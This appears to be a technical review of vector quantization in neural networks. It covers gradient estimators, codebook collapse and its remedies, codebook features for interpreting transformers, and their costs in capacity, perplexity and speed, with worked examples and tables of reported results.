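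Huh and colleagues propose three changes. The first gives all codes a shared, learned scale and shift, so that the whole codebook can follow the encoder's outputs when they drift. The second, alternating optimization, splits into two phases what normally happens at once. In one phase the encoder learns to produce outputs close to the codes, and in the other the decoder learns to work with the codes as they are. This keeps the main loss from training the encoder with bad gradients while its outputs are still far from the codes. The third corrects a delay in the codebook loss, which moves a code towards the encoder's current output. The same training step also changes the encoder, so the code always moves towards an outdated position. Huh and colleagues report better results in image classification and generation.

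Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, object that the correction for the delay needs an extra setting that someone has to tune. Their version adds a term to the straight-through formula:

$$\tilde q = a + \text{sg}(q - a) + \tfrac{2}{d}\big(q - \text{sg}(q)\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of vectors that the layer quantizes in one batch. The extra term is zero in the forward pass. In the backward pass it sends a small share of the main loss's gradient to the chosen code, which the standard formula leaves out. Their full method also updates codes that no input chose, and it improved the reconstruction of face images.

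The rotation trick of Fifty and colleagues addresses a different weakness. With the straight-through estimator, every input that chooses the same code and meets the same gradient there moves by the same amount in the same direction, whether it is right next to the code or at the edge of the region. The rotation trick writes the quantizer's output as

$$\tilde q = \left[\frac{\lVert q \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}\,R\right] a,$$

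where $R$ is the rotation that turns $a$ to point in the direction of $q$. The output is still exactly $q$. The backward pass treats the bracket as a constant, so a gradient $g$ at the code becomes $\frac{\lVert q \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert} R^\top g$ at the input. This keeps the angle between the gradient and the vector the same on both sides of the quantizer, whereas the straight-through estimator keeps the gradient's direction and size.

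Suppose two inputs, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both choose the code (1, 0). The inputs have length 1, are 1.2 apart, and lie 37 degrees to either side of the code. Suppose also that the gradient at the code is (1, 0), so the loss would fall if the output moved left, and that we take a step of 0.1.

| | First input moves to | Second input moves to | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied gradient | (0.70, 0.60) | (0.70, −0.60) | 1.20 |
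| Rotated gradient | (0.72, 0.54) | (0.72, −0.54) | 1.08 |

The rotated gradients are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), so each input moves back along its own direction and the two come closer together. If the gradient is (−1, 0) instead, the rotated gradients move the inputs to (0.88, 0.66) and (0.88, −0.66), which are 1.32 apart, while copying the gradient again leaves the distance at 1.20. Fifty and colleagues argue that both effects are useful, because pulling inputs together can bring them closer to their code and pushing them apart can move some into the regions of other codes.

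The trick improved results in all 11 training set-ups in which it was tested, with no noticeable change in training time. In one model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the share of codes in use rose from 2 to 27 per cent. The reconstruction FID, which measures how far reconstructed images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), fell from 5.0 to 1.1. These gains are large, but the baseline used very few of its codes and so had a lot of room to improve.

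Later comparisons are less favourable to the rotation trick. *SCAR-GS* (2026), which compresses three-dimensional scenes, found that it gave almost the same image quality as the straight-through estimator, which produced files 6 per cent smaller. *SCAR-GS* still recommends the rotation trick because it made training more stable.

*StableVQ* (2026) criticizes the scaling factor $\lVert q \rVert / \lVert a \rVert$. An input of (0.4, 0.3) also chooses the code (1, 0), and because it is half as long as the code, the factor doubles its gradient even though the code is a poor match. The paper's alternative, Dynamic STE, compares the quantization errors within a batch and weakens the gradients of inputs far from their codes, without strengthening any others. In a 15-epoch comparison on images, with the same method for keeping codes in use, both estimators used the whole codebook, but Dynamic STE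 reconstructed them substantially better.

That makes Dynamic STE the most promising of the recent estimators for images, but the only evidence is one short experiment by its developers. Work on language models has mostly kept to the ordinary straight-through estimator. *Trainable Vector Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compresses a model's weights with codebooks and presents this estimator as new to that task.

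### What codebook features do differently

Tamkin and colleagues also use the straight-through estimator, but unlike in a VQ-VAE, the prediction loss trains the codes directly. Its gradient goes only to the $k$ codes that the layer chose for a token. VQ-VAE training only pulls a code toward the average of its inputs, but training a codebook model also moves the code in whatever direction improves next-token prediction, so the code may end up some distance from the activations it represents.

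Second, they describe no commitment loss. The stop-gradient in their reconstruction loss makes it act only as a codebook loss. Without the stop-gradient, it would also act like a commitment loss with $\beta = 1$, pulling activations toward their codes, which could do more harm to a pretrained network than to an encoder trained from scratch.

The codebook layer may also need a commitment loss less. Because the layer ignores an activation's length, there is no benefit to making activations longer. Activations can still flip between codes, but with $k = 8$ a flip usually replaces one of the eight codes, which should disturb the output less than in the single-code example.

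Tamkin and colleagues separated the contributions of these gradients in an experiment. They froze the original network and trained only the codes on its attention heads, once with the prediction loss and once with only the reconstruction loss. They compared both with training everything together. The figures are percentages of correct next tokens, except for the model of a finite state machine (a simple system that moves between numbered states), where they are percentages of valid moves.

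| Model | Codes only, reconstruction loss | Codes only, prediction loss | Codes and network together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 1 layer | 51.7 | 47.1 | 57.9 |
| Finite state machine, 4 layers | 43.4 | 58.5 | 96.4 |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | 28.4 | 31.2 | 46.2 |

Training the codes on the prediction loss helped in two of the three models and hurt in the third. Training the network as well helped much more in all three. For the Wikipedia model, part of that gain probably comes from further training on Wikipedia text, which the frozen network never received. Extra training on the task doesn't explain the gain for the finite state machine, because the original model had already learned that task almost perfectly. The network had to adapt to the codes, and the weights that compute its quantized activations could do so only because the straight-through estimator gave them a gradient,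 though a biased one.

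## Why many codes go unused and what keeps them in use

Each training step updates only the codes that the quantizer selects, whether the update comes from a codebook loss, a moving average or the prediction loss. Unselected codes stay unchanged, and in many trained models most of the codebook ends up unused. A code is dead if the quantizer never selects it on an evaluation set. Codebook collapse means that a few codes receive nearly all assignments, which can happen even when no code is dead.

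Enlarging the codebook doesn't by itself increase the number of codes used. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, trained ordinary VQ-VAEs on ImageNet photographs. With 16,384 codes, the model used 2.5 per cent of them, and with 100,000 it used 0.4 per cent, which is about 400 codes in both cases.

### Two measures of code use

The simplest measure is the share of codes that the model chooses at least once. It ignores how often the model chooses each code, so researchers also report the effective number of codes,

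$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all assignments that go to code $i$. This number is $C$ if all codes are equally common and 1 if a single code takes everything.

If a model chooses the four codes in a codebook 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent of the time, the share of codes in use is 100 per cent. The common code contributes $-0.97 \ln 0.97 \approx 0.030$ to the entropy, and each rare code contributes $-0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.046$. The entropy is therefore about 0.168, and its exponential, the perplexity, is about 1.2, so the model uses the codebook almost as if it had only one code.

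The effective number can also be misleading. With four codes, it is 2 if two codes take half the assignments each and the other two are dead. It is also about 2 if one code takes 81 per cent and the other three split the rest evenly, although no code is dead. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both measures.

The number of dead codes and the effective number of codes both need careful interpretation in a codebook transformer. A code that looks dead on a small evaluation set may be used on a larger one. When a layer activates $k$ different codes for every token, no code can account for more than $1/k$ of the activations, so the effective number can't fall below $k$, and a value of 8 would mean total collapse in a model with $k = 8$.

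### How a code dies

Lu and colleagues, in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace dead codes to encoder drift, which means that the encoder's output for the same input keeps changing during training. A code dies in four steps:

1. A training step changes the encoder's parameters. All inputs share these parameters, so the outputs shift even for inputs that were not in the batch.
2. The same step moves only the codes that the inputs in the batch chose.
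3. An output whose code has stood still drifts closer to some other code, and the quantizer starts to choose that one instead.
4. The old code gets no more updates, while the outputs around it may keep moving away.

For example, suppose two inputs have encoder outputs at 0 and 2 on a line, with code A at 0 and code B at 2. The next seven batches contain only the first input. Each batch shifts both outputs by −0.3, and code A moves with the first one.

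| | First output | Second output | Code A | Code B | Second input chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | B |
| After six batches | −1.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 2 | B |
| After seven batches | −2.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 | 2 | A |
| After code A settles between the two | −2.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 2 | A |

Code B is now dead, and it stays dead even if the drift stops. Each input matched its own code exactly at the start, but both now share a code at a distance of 1. A gap like the seven batches without the second input can occur in practice because many codes in a codebook of thousands depend on rare inputs.

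Dead codes may also make the drift worse. The error of the straight-through gradient can grow with the distance between an input and its code, so an encoder whose inputs have lost their codes trains on poorer gradients, which can make its outputs drift even more. *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this feedback loop by multiplying the encoder's learning rate by factors between 0.1 and 10. As the factor rose, the outputs drifted more, inputs switched codes more often, code use collapsed and the reconstructed images became extremely poor. With drift propagation and resets, two remedies described below, the outputs still drifted more at higher learning rates, but code use and image quality hardly changed. Drift therefore seems to do serious damage only when the codes can't follow it.

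If this explanation is right, larger batches should keep more codes in use, because each step updates more of them. *Beyond Stationarity* reports that larger batches improved reconstruction in a VQ-VAE with 64 codes, although that test measured image quality, not code use.

Codes can also go unused without any drift. Fang and colleagues drew inputs at random from one disc and codes from another of the same size, with no training. The inputs used 2 per cent of the codes when the discs were far apart and all of them when the discs coincided, and the effective number of codes rose from 3.8 to 345. Codes go unused when they are far from the inputs, whether they started there or drift left them there.

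### Starting codes near the data and resetting them

One remedy is to place the codes among the encoder's outputs before training starts. K-means groups the outputs into clusters and puts a code at the average of each cluster. This fixes a bad start, but codes can still fall out of use later, as in the example above, where both codes began in exactly the right place. Lu and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment for *NSVQ*. They trained an ordinary autoencoder until it stopped improving, placed the codes with k-means, and then found that code use still fell when they continued training with the quantizer in place.

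Resets revive dead codes during training by moving them to where there are inputs. In the example, moving code B from 2 to −0.1 would give the second input its own code again. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, counted how often the quantizer chose each code over the last ten batches. If the count stayed below a threshold, they replaced the code with an average of recent encoder outputs. A threshold of 2 worked best. They also initialized the codes with encoder outputs and shortened them from 64 numbers to 16. On ImageNet, each of these changes raised the effective number of codes and lowered the reconstruction error.

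Many researchers believed that a VQ-VAE with two levels of codes reconstructs images better than a VQ-VAE with one. To compare the two designs fairly, Reyhanian and Wiskott gave them the same capacity and reduced collapse in both, and the difference almost disappeared. Collapse can thus make one architecture look worse than another for reasons largely unrelated to its design.

Resets become less effective as the codebook grows. In ImageNet tests by Fang and colleagues, a reset-based method raised the share of codes in use from 2.5 to 22 per cent with 16,384 codes, but only from 0.4 to 4 per cent with 100,000. With 16,384 codes, the method's quantizer also took about ten times as long to run as the ordinary one.

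A quantizer can also choose at random among the nearby codes, with higher probabilities for closer ones, as Gumbel-Softmax does. The second-closest code is then sometimes chosen, and each time it moves towards the inputs. In the example, the second input would occasionally be assigned to code B, which would keep B close enough to be chosen again. According to Fang and colleagues, such methods still leave many codes unused when the codebook is large.

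### Shorter codes

Shortening the codes can greatly increase the share that gets used. Chang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization*, compare two versions of an image model with 16,384 codes. The model used 97 per cent of the codebook when each code had 8 numbers, but only 0.29 per cent, or about 48 codes, when each had 256. This is probably because points lie closer together in a space with fewer dimensions, so a code that starts in the wrong place is more likely to have some inputs nearby.

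But a short code can express less. Chang and colleagues also trained models that used all their codes at every code length, and in those models longer codes did better. The reconstruction FID (lower is better) was 1.47 with 8 numbers per code and 1.30 with 256. Shortening the codes therefore avoids collapse but lowers quality somewhat, a loss that other remedies don't require.

Code length may matter for language models too. Tamkin and colleagues got better results with the short codes of attention heads and grouped codebooks than with full-width MLP codes. Better code use could be part of the reason, although grouping would help even if code use stayed the same.

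### Moving the whole codebook at once

Several methods avoid the original problem, which is that a training step moves only the chosen codes. SimVQ keeps the underlying codes fixed and multiplies them all by one trained matrix. When the quantizer chooses a code, the gradient changes the matrix, which moves all the other codes too. SimVQ is related to the shared scale and shift that Huh and colleagues proposed. In the example, a shared shift would have solved the problem, because the drift moved both outputs by the same amount and code B would have moved along with code A.

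A matrix can move the codes only in limited ways, though. *Beyond Stationarity* points out that when each code is a single number, the matrix is only a scale factor. It can stretch the codebook, but the codes will rarely end up at the centres of the clusters. In the example, a scale factor couldn't move code A away from 0. Lu and colleagues instead propose TransVQ, which passes the codes through a small transformer layer. The layer treats each code as a token and can move the codes more flexibly.

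Chang and colleagues' VQBridge also uses transformer blocks. It compresses groups of codes into single vectors, passes information between them, and expands them back into a full codebook. Only the finished codebook remains after training, so the method doesn't slow the model down in use. VQBridge kept every code in use in codebooks of up to 262,000 codes. A linear map kept all the codes in a 16,384-code codebook in use only as long as the learning rate stayed high. When the rate was lowered during training, as is common, many codes fell out of use. However, *NSVQ* reports full use for SimVQ with 65,536 codes, so this loss of codes probably depends on the details of training.

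Drift propagation keeps the codes separate but also updates some that the quantizer didn't choose. NS-VQ, the other method in *Beyond Stationarity*, moves each unchosen code $c_i$ towards the current input $a$ by an amount proportional to

$$e^{-\lVert a - c_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}\,(a - c_i).$$

The exponential makes the pull much weaker for distant codes. At the start of training $2\sigma^2 = 1$, so the exponential is 0.78 for a code at a distance of 0.5 and 0.02 for a code at a distance of 2. The value of $2\sigma^2$ then shrinks by a tenth after every pass through the data, until almost no codes move except the chosen ones. Lu and colleagues derived the rule by estimating how far a training step on one input shifts the outputs for others, but found that pulling codes towards the input worked better than moving them by the estimated shift. The name is therefore a little misleading, since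 the final rule keeps nearby codes close to the current inputs rather than following the drift.

*NSVQ* combines a version of this rule with resets, then eliminates the drift by freezing the encoder once the commitment loss has gone ten epochs without a new low. After that, only the codes and the decoder continue to learn.

Fang and colleagues add a loss that pulls the mean and spread of the codes towards those of the encoder's outputs. Every code contributes to both, so every code gets a gradient. At the end of the example, the outputs have a mean of −1.1 and the codes a mean of 0.45, so the loss would pull both codes to the left, including the dead one.

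The following results are all from image models trained on ImageNet. The studies have different starting points, so each row is best read by itself.

| Change | Codes | Share in use before | Share in use after | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | 16,384 | 2.5% | 22% | Fang and colleagues |
| Matching the mean and spread | 16,384 | 2.5% | 100% | Fang and colleagues |
| Codes of 8 numbers instead of 256 | 16,384 | 0.29% | 97% | Chang and colleagues |
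| VQBridge | 16,384 | 0.29% | 100% | Chang and colleagues |
| SimVQ | 65,536 | 1.4% | 100% | Lu and colleagues |
| Drift propagation | 65,536 | 1.4% | 99.1% | Lu and colleagues |
| Drift propagation and resets | 65,536 | 1.4% | 100% | Lu and colleagues |

Matching the mean and spread also made code use very even. The effective number of codes used was about 15,500 out of 16,384, compared with 361 for the ordinary VQ-VAE.

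### Full use is not the same as good codes

An image model can use its whole codebook and still have poor codes. VQBridge used every code whether or not the learning rate fell during training, yet lowering the rate improved the reconstruction FID from 2.61 to 1.30.

In another test, Fang and colleagues swapped different quantizers with 4,096 codes into the same pretrained image model and gave each the same inputs. The ordinary quantizer used 38 per cent of its codes, with an effective number of 1,300. Moving-average updates raised the share to 99.9 per cent and the effective number to 1,807. But the reconstructions got worse, with FID rising from 1.25 to 1.69, and the average distance between inputs and codes also increased.

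*NSVQ* has an even starker example, in which Lu and colleagues trained the same image generator on codes from several models and measured the quality of the new images by FID. The generator scored 20.1 with codes from SimVQ, which uses its whole codebook, and 19.6 with codes from an ordinary model of the kind that used 1.4 per cent of its codebook. Codes from the full *NSVQ* method gave a better score of 16.6. Low use is a sign of a problem in these models, but raising it is only worthwhile if the codes also fit the inputs better.

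### Unused codes in transformers

Tamkin and colleagues counted the active codes in a small transformer trained on digit strings from the finite state machine. The transformer has four layers and a codebook of 10,000 codes on every attention head and MLP block, with $k = 1$. The counts cover about 1.3 million tokens.

| Layer | Active codes per attention head | Active codes in the MLP block |
|---|---|---|
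| 1 | 40 to 49 | 11 |
| 2 | 293 to 657 | 1,027 |
| 3 | 1,103 to 3,071 | 943 |
| 4 | 282 to 1,233 | 247 |

In total, 13,855 of the 200,000 codes were active, or about 7 per cent. At least some of this disuse has a harmless explanation, although it looks like the collapse in image models. The attention heads and the MLP block of each layer run in parallel in this model, so the first MLP block receives only the embedding of the current token. The text consists of ten different digits, so the block can produce hardly more than ten different outputs, and 11 codes are about as many as it could use.

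The deeper layers combine information from several tokens, so they have more to represent, and they use more codes. It's hard to tell whether they use as many as they should. The task has 100 states and 686 combinations of a state with the digit after it, so around 1,000 active codes in the second and third MLP blocks is at least plausible. Small batches probably didn't cause the dead codes, because every training step contained 65,536 tokens, more than six per code in a codebook.

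The experience with images may carry over only in part. Tamkin and colleagues found no benefit from starting the codes with k-means, though they were commenting on training in general, not on dead codes. A possible reason, for models with $k$ above 1, is that k-means puts each code at the centre of a cluster, where it can stand in for a whole activation. A layer with $k = 8$ adds eight such codes, so its output would start out several times too long. Resetting a dead code to a live activation could cause a similar problem, unless the new code were made shorter.

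They also found that starting with fewer codes gave lower accuracy than starting with more codes than the model needed, and they suggest that dead codes play some role in training. Perhaps a large codebook helps by giving each activation a better first match. If codes of 64 numbers start in random directions, the best of 100 codes has a cosine similarity of about 0.31 to a given activation, and the best of 10,000 about 0.46. Most of the 10,000 may never be needed again, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will be. If this is right, removing unused codes after training would be better than starting with a small codebook.

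In the one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, code use seemed to follow a power law, with a few codes active extremely often and many hardly ever. (The paper describes this model in one place as having codebooks only on its attention heads, and in another as having them on its MLP block too.) Tamkin and colleagues compare the pattern to Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a language is about half as frequent as the most common one, the third a third as frequent, and so on. If 10,000 codes followed this law exactly, the most common would take 10 per cent of the assignments, and even with every code in use, the effective number of codes would be only about 740.

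### Do unused codes make a model harder to interpret?

A dead code adds nothing to the residual stream, so anyone trying to understand the model can ignore it. It still uses memory and some computation, because the layer compares every activation with it. In the finite-state-machine model, more than nine tenths of the codebook parameters could be deleted without changing the model's output on the evaluation text. On new text, though, a deleted code might have been among the best matches, and the layer would then choose a different code.

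Collapse is more harmful if it leaves so few live codes that unrelated features have to share them. But a shortage of codes can't be the only reason for sharing. Tamkin and colleagues found that several states of the machine shared codes even in codebooks with thousands of unused codes, so reviving those codes might not end the sharing.

Uneven use can make both rare and very frequent codes hard to interpret. If a code is active only five times in a million tokens, a reader has just five passages to interpret it from. There are plenty of passages for a code that is active on most tokens, but they may have nothing obvious in common. When Quirke and colleagues trained on-off features on frozen models, they also found very frequent features that were hard to interpret.

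Perfectly even use would be a poor goal for a codebook that people want to read, because some concepts are much more common in text than others. Girls appear in stories far more often than volcanoes, for example. A method that forced all codes to be equally frequent would tend to split "girl" over many codes and put "volcano" in the same code as other rare things. Even use is better suited to compression, since a codebook carries the most information when all codes are equally common. For interpretability, it makes more sense to check whether rare concepts have their own codes than to aim for the highest possible effective number of codes.

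## What the bottleneck costs in prediction accuracy and speed

Even without dead codes, a codebook limits the information a component can pass on to at most the number of bits needed to record which codes were selected.

### Capacity in bits

A layer that adds up $k$ of its $C$ codes has "$C$ choose $k$" possible outputs, since the order of the codes in a sum makes no difference. Picking out one of $N$ possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so the capacity of the codebook is

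$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k} = \log_2 \frac{C\,(C-1)\cdots(C-k+1)}{k!}.$$

For $C = 10{,}000$ and $k = 8$, there are about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ combinations, or 91 bits. Tamkin and colleagues give 14 bits for $k = 1$ (13.3, rounded up) and 804 bits for $k = 100$. By comparison, a vector of 1,024 numbers takes 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number and 4,096 bits at 4 bits per number.

These capacities are for one codebook, but an attention layer in the largest model has 16, one per head. With $k = 8$, the layer can pass on 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per token, about an eleventh of the 16,384. With $k = 64$, each head can pass on 555 bits and the layer 8,880, more than twice the capacity of the vector stored at 4 bits per number. Tamkin and colleagues describe codebooks as transmitting much less than 4-bit activations, which is true of each codebook in their comparison but not of a whole attention layer with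 $k = 64$.

Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. A head with $k = 8$ therefore has enough bits to identify five tokens, while a head with a single code has too few to identify one. *CodeUnlearn* (Wu, Dossou and Liu, 2024) ran into this limit in a stricter design, which places one codebook after the attention output joins the residual stream, so nothing can bypass it at that point. The paper reports that performance dropped significantly with one active code per token, so it uses several.

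Codes carry less information than their capacity allows because some are much more common than others. If the use of 10,000 codes followed Zipf's law, the effective number of codes would be about 740, and a single choice would carry at most 9.5 bits on average instead of 13.3.

### Perplexity and accuracy on text

Tamkin and colleagues compare their large codebook models with two ordinary Pythia models, one of the same original size and one with 160 million parameters. They trained all of these models further on Wikipedia articles. The perplexities below are the exponentials of the losses they report, and the capacities are calculated with the formula above.

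| Model | Active codes per layer | Bits per layer | Loss | Perplexity | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | – | 16,384 | 2.41 | 11.1 | 50.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | – | – | 2.72 | 15.2 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention, $k = 8$ | 128 | 1,456 | 2.74 | 15.5 | 46.7% |
| 410M, attention, $k = 64$ | 1,024 | 8,880 | 2.55 | 12.8 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP, $k = 100$ | 100 | 804 | 3.03 | 20.7 | 42.5% |
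| 410M, grouped MLP, $k = 64$ | 1,024 | 8,880 | 2.57 | 13.1 | 48.5% |

(The capacity of the grouped model assumes that each of its 16 codebooks has the default 10,000 codes.)

Tamkin and colleagues call the loss of performance modest. In the model they study most closely, which has attention codebooks and $k = 8$, perplexity rises by 39 per cent, and the model predicts text about as well as the ordinary model with 160 million parameters. So the codebooks cancel out the benefit of making the model two and a half times as large, and they also add about 246 million parameters. These drawbacks seem large if the aim is a good language model, but they may be acceptable for research, where a model that people can read could be more useful than a slightly better one.

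Raising $k$ from 8 to 64 removes more than half of the extra loss, but it also increases the number of active codes a reader has to track for each token, from 3,072 to 24,576 across the 24 layers. At $k = 64$, each head adds up as many codes as its activation has dimensions.

The four codebook models rank in almost the same order by accuracy as by capacity, but they also differ in other ways. Only the two attention models differ in $k$ alone. The grouped MLP model also used a higher learning rate for its codes, which improved its accuracy. The single MLP codebook might have done better with the same setting, so its perplexity of 20.7 probably overstates how much quantizing MLP blocks reduces accuracy.

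Codebooks reduce accuracy much less in the one-layer model of children's stories. Without codebooks, the model has a perplexity of 4.8 after further training on the stories. Attention codebooks with $k = 8$ raise this to 5.3, and MLP codebooks with $k = 100$ leave it at 4.8. Tamkin and colleagues also report a perplexity of 6.2 for the original model before further training. Both codebook models do better than that, but so does the model without codebooks after the same training, so the improvement doesn't come from the codebooks.

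MLP codebooks with $k = 100$ don't worsen prediction here, but they raise perplexity by 86 per cent in the large model. Depth is one likely reason. In a 24-layer network, later blocks work on a stream that already contains errors from earlier codebooks, whereas a single-layer network has no earlier layers to introduce errors. The text may also matter, because children's stories are easier to predict than Wikipedia articles. The models differ in both depth and text, so the results can't separate these explanations.

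None of the large models has codebooks on both its attention heads and its MLP blocks, so we don't know how much quantizing both would degrade performance at that size. It would probably do so more than quantizing either alone. On a synthetic task, a small model with codebooks on both came close to the original model's accuracy only at $k = 128$, while one with codebooks only on attention did so at $k = 1$.

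### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of the accuracy that remains after adding the bottleneck depends on starting from a trained network and continuing to train its weights along with the codes. Accuracy was much lower when Tamkin and colleagues froze the original network and trained only the codes. They also trained the whole network and its codes from random starting values.

| Model | Pretrained start | Random start |
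|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 1 layer | 57.9 | 55.7 |
| Finite state machine, 4 layers | 96.4 | 52.4 |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | 46.2 | 38.5 |

The figures are percentages of correct next tokens, or of valid moves for the finite state machine. (The main results give 46.7 per cent instead of 46.2 for what seems to be the same Wikipedia model.) The drop for the Wikipedia model is little evidence about codebooks, because that model started from random values and saw only the Wikipedia text, while Pythia had already trained on a far larger collection. An ordinary network trained from random values would have the same disadvantage.

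The finite state machine is better evidence, because an ordinary network learns that task almost perfectly. A network trained with codebooks from the start reached only 52.4 per cent, lower than the 58.5 per cent from training codes on a frozen network. Perhaps the codes and activations both keep changing early in training, so neither has anything stable to adapt to. However, Tamkin and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each of these tests, and a lower learning rate or a gradual introduction of the codebooks might have helped.

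### Speed

Tamkin and colleagues measured how many tokens per second their models generate on an A100 GPU. They also tested FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, in place of the matrix multiplication that compares an activation with every code.

| Original model | No codebooks | Codebooks with FAISS | Codebooks without FAISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 57.5 | 37.4 (−35%) | 27.9 (−51%) |
| 410M | 14.8 | 7.2 (−51%) | 4.6 (−69%) |

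When speeds are converted to time per token, the larger model takes 68 milliseconds without codebooks, 217 with codebooks, and 139 with codebooks and FAISS. The codebooks add about 150 milliseconds, and FAISS removes about half of the added time in both the larger and smaller models.

The comparisons explain only part of the slowdown. They take one multiplication per codebook parameter, or about 246 million per token. The rest of the model also does roughly one per parameter, so the comparisons increase the arithmetic by about 60 per cent, yet the time more than triples. The remaining slowdown probably comes from running hundreds of separate searches, selecting the top codes in each, and moving the codes through memory. Tamkin and colleagues expect that specialized code could reduce such overheads.

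Adding up the chosen codes takes little compute because there are only $k$ of them. A sparse autoencoder may need a second large matrix multiplication to combine all its directions, even though most have a strength of zero. But people can switch off a sparse autoencoder when they aren't studying the model, while a codebook model always needs its codebooks. The self-ablating models of Ferrao and colleagues need extra computation only during training, when the network computes a restricted and an unrestricted version of its residual stream side by side.

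### No larger codebook models

Nobody appears to have published a codebook language model of this kind with more than 410 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the bottleneck raises perplexity more or less as models grow. Larger models have wider activations and more layers in which errors can build up, but they also have more heads, each with its own codebook. The results on one small and one medium-sized model, trained on different text, aren't enough to extrapolate from.

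Some later interpretability work fits codebooks to frozen models. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) takes the hidden states from one layer of a language model, assigns each to its nearest code, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the original states. The language model never runs on the codes, so its perplexity and speed don't change, and the codebook can be small. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* uses 400 codes for a model that classifies film reviews. With only 50, several concepts had to share a code, and with 800 or more, many codes went unused.

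Other researchers do build vector quantization into large language models, but they quantize something other than a component's output.

### Quantizing only the attention keys

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The weight of an earlier token depends on the dot product of its key with the current token's query, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Each token is compared with all earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

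Lingle (2023), in *Transformer-VQ*, replaces each key with the nearest of 512 codes and leaves the values continuous. Two tokens with the same key code now get the same weight, so the head can add up their values in advance. If $q$ is the query, $n_i$ the number of earlier tokens with key code $c_i$, and $U_i$ the sum of their values, the output is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{q \cdot c_i}\, U_i}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot c_i}\, n_i}.$$

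Suppose three earlier tokens have the key codes A, B and A and the values 1, 5 and 3, and that $e^{q \cdot c}$ is 2 for A and 1 for B. The weighted average computed token by token is (2·1 + 1·5 + 2·3) / (2 + 1 + 2) = 2.6. The average computed by code, with A's two values summed to 4, is (2·4 + 1·5) / (2·2 + 1·1), which is also 2.6. Grouping adds no error beyond the error from quantizing the keys. The real model handles up to 1,024 of the most recent tokens individually, to account for their exact positions, and groups all earlier tokens.

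A token then needs at most about 1,500 comparisons, however long the text is. In training, a Transformer-VQ model with 190 million parameters ran more than three times as fast as a comparable model with full attention on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and more than twelve times as fast on sequences of 32,768. Transformer-VQ saves time because comparisons with codes replace a much larger number of comparisons with tokens. The codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues slow a model down because they add comparisons to a network that still does all its usual work.

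A model with 1.3 billion parameters also predicted text almost as well as the best earlier model on PG-19, a collection of old books, with a perplexity per word of 26.6 against 26.5. Perplexity per word is higher than perplexity per token, so these numbers aren't comparable with those above. On Wikipedia text, doubling the codebook from 256 to 512 codes and again to 1,024 lowered the loss by about half a per cent each time. These tests don't isolate quantization's effect on accuracy, though, because the rival models differ in many other ways.

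*Online Vector Quantized Attention* (Alonso, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) isolated the effect of quantization by comparing two models that differ only in whether some layers quantize their attention keys. The models had to read a long list of key-value pairs and then recall the values paired with certain keys. After training on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, the ordinary model was nearly perfect even at 48,000 tokens. The quantized model began to fail before 4,000, and increasing the codebook from 1,000 to 3,000 codes helped less and less. A small increase in average perplexity can therefore hide a large loss in a specific ability. Codebook features quantize a head's output rather than its attention keys, so they may not fail in the same way, but average loss on Wikipedia can't rule out a similar problem.

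Alonso and colleagues greatly improved recall by building the key codes afresh from each text as the model reads it. A key that is unlike all existing codes becomes a new code, and any other key is averaged into the nearest one. On PG-19, the loss at 10,000 tokens was within about 0.02 of the full-attention baseline, a difference of about 2 per cent in perplexity. The models had fewer than 500 million parameters.

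van den Dool, Forré and colleagues (2026), in *AVQ-Attention-2*, go a step further for images and video. Their codebook only decides which keys belong together. The model then attends to the average of the actual keys in each group, and treats nearby tokens exactly. It runs faster than FlashAttention, a highly optimized version of exact attention, with little or no loss in quality. Both improvements come from giving up fixed codes, which is fine for speed but would defeat the purpose of a codebook that people want to read, since a code has to mean the same thing from one text to the next.

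### Predicting concepts as an extra task

Codes can also be prediction targets. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptLM, which has the same basic design as the Intern-NCP Team's 8.9-billion-parameter model. ConceptLM uses codes to predict a summary of the next four tokens, called a concept, and adds the prediction to its continuous token vectors. Its codebooks have only 64 codes each.

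Adding concept layers improved the Pythia models that Liu, Song and colleagues trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia 410M, perplexity on the training collection fell from 8.88 to 8.70, and average accuracy on nine standard tests rose from 47.5 to 48.3 per cent. Perplexity fell further in the 160-million-parameter version, from 12.56 to 10.93. An existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 47.6 on four tests after further training with concept layers, compared with 47.5 after the same training without them and 47.2 with two extra ordinary layers instead. The model with concept layers also ran the test set 13 per cent faster than the one with two extra ordinary layers, because concept layers process only a quarter as many positions.

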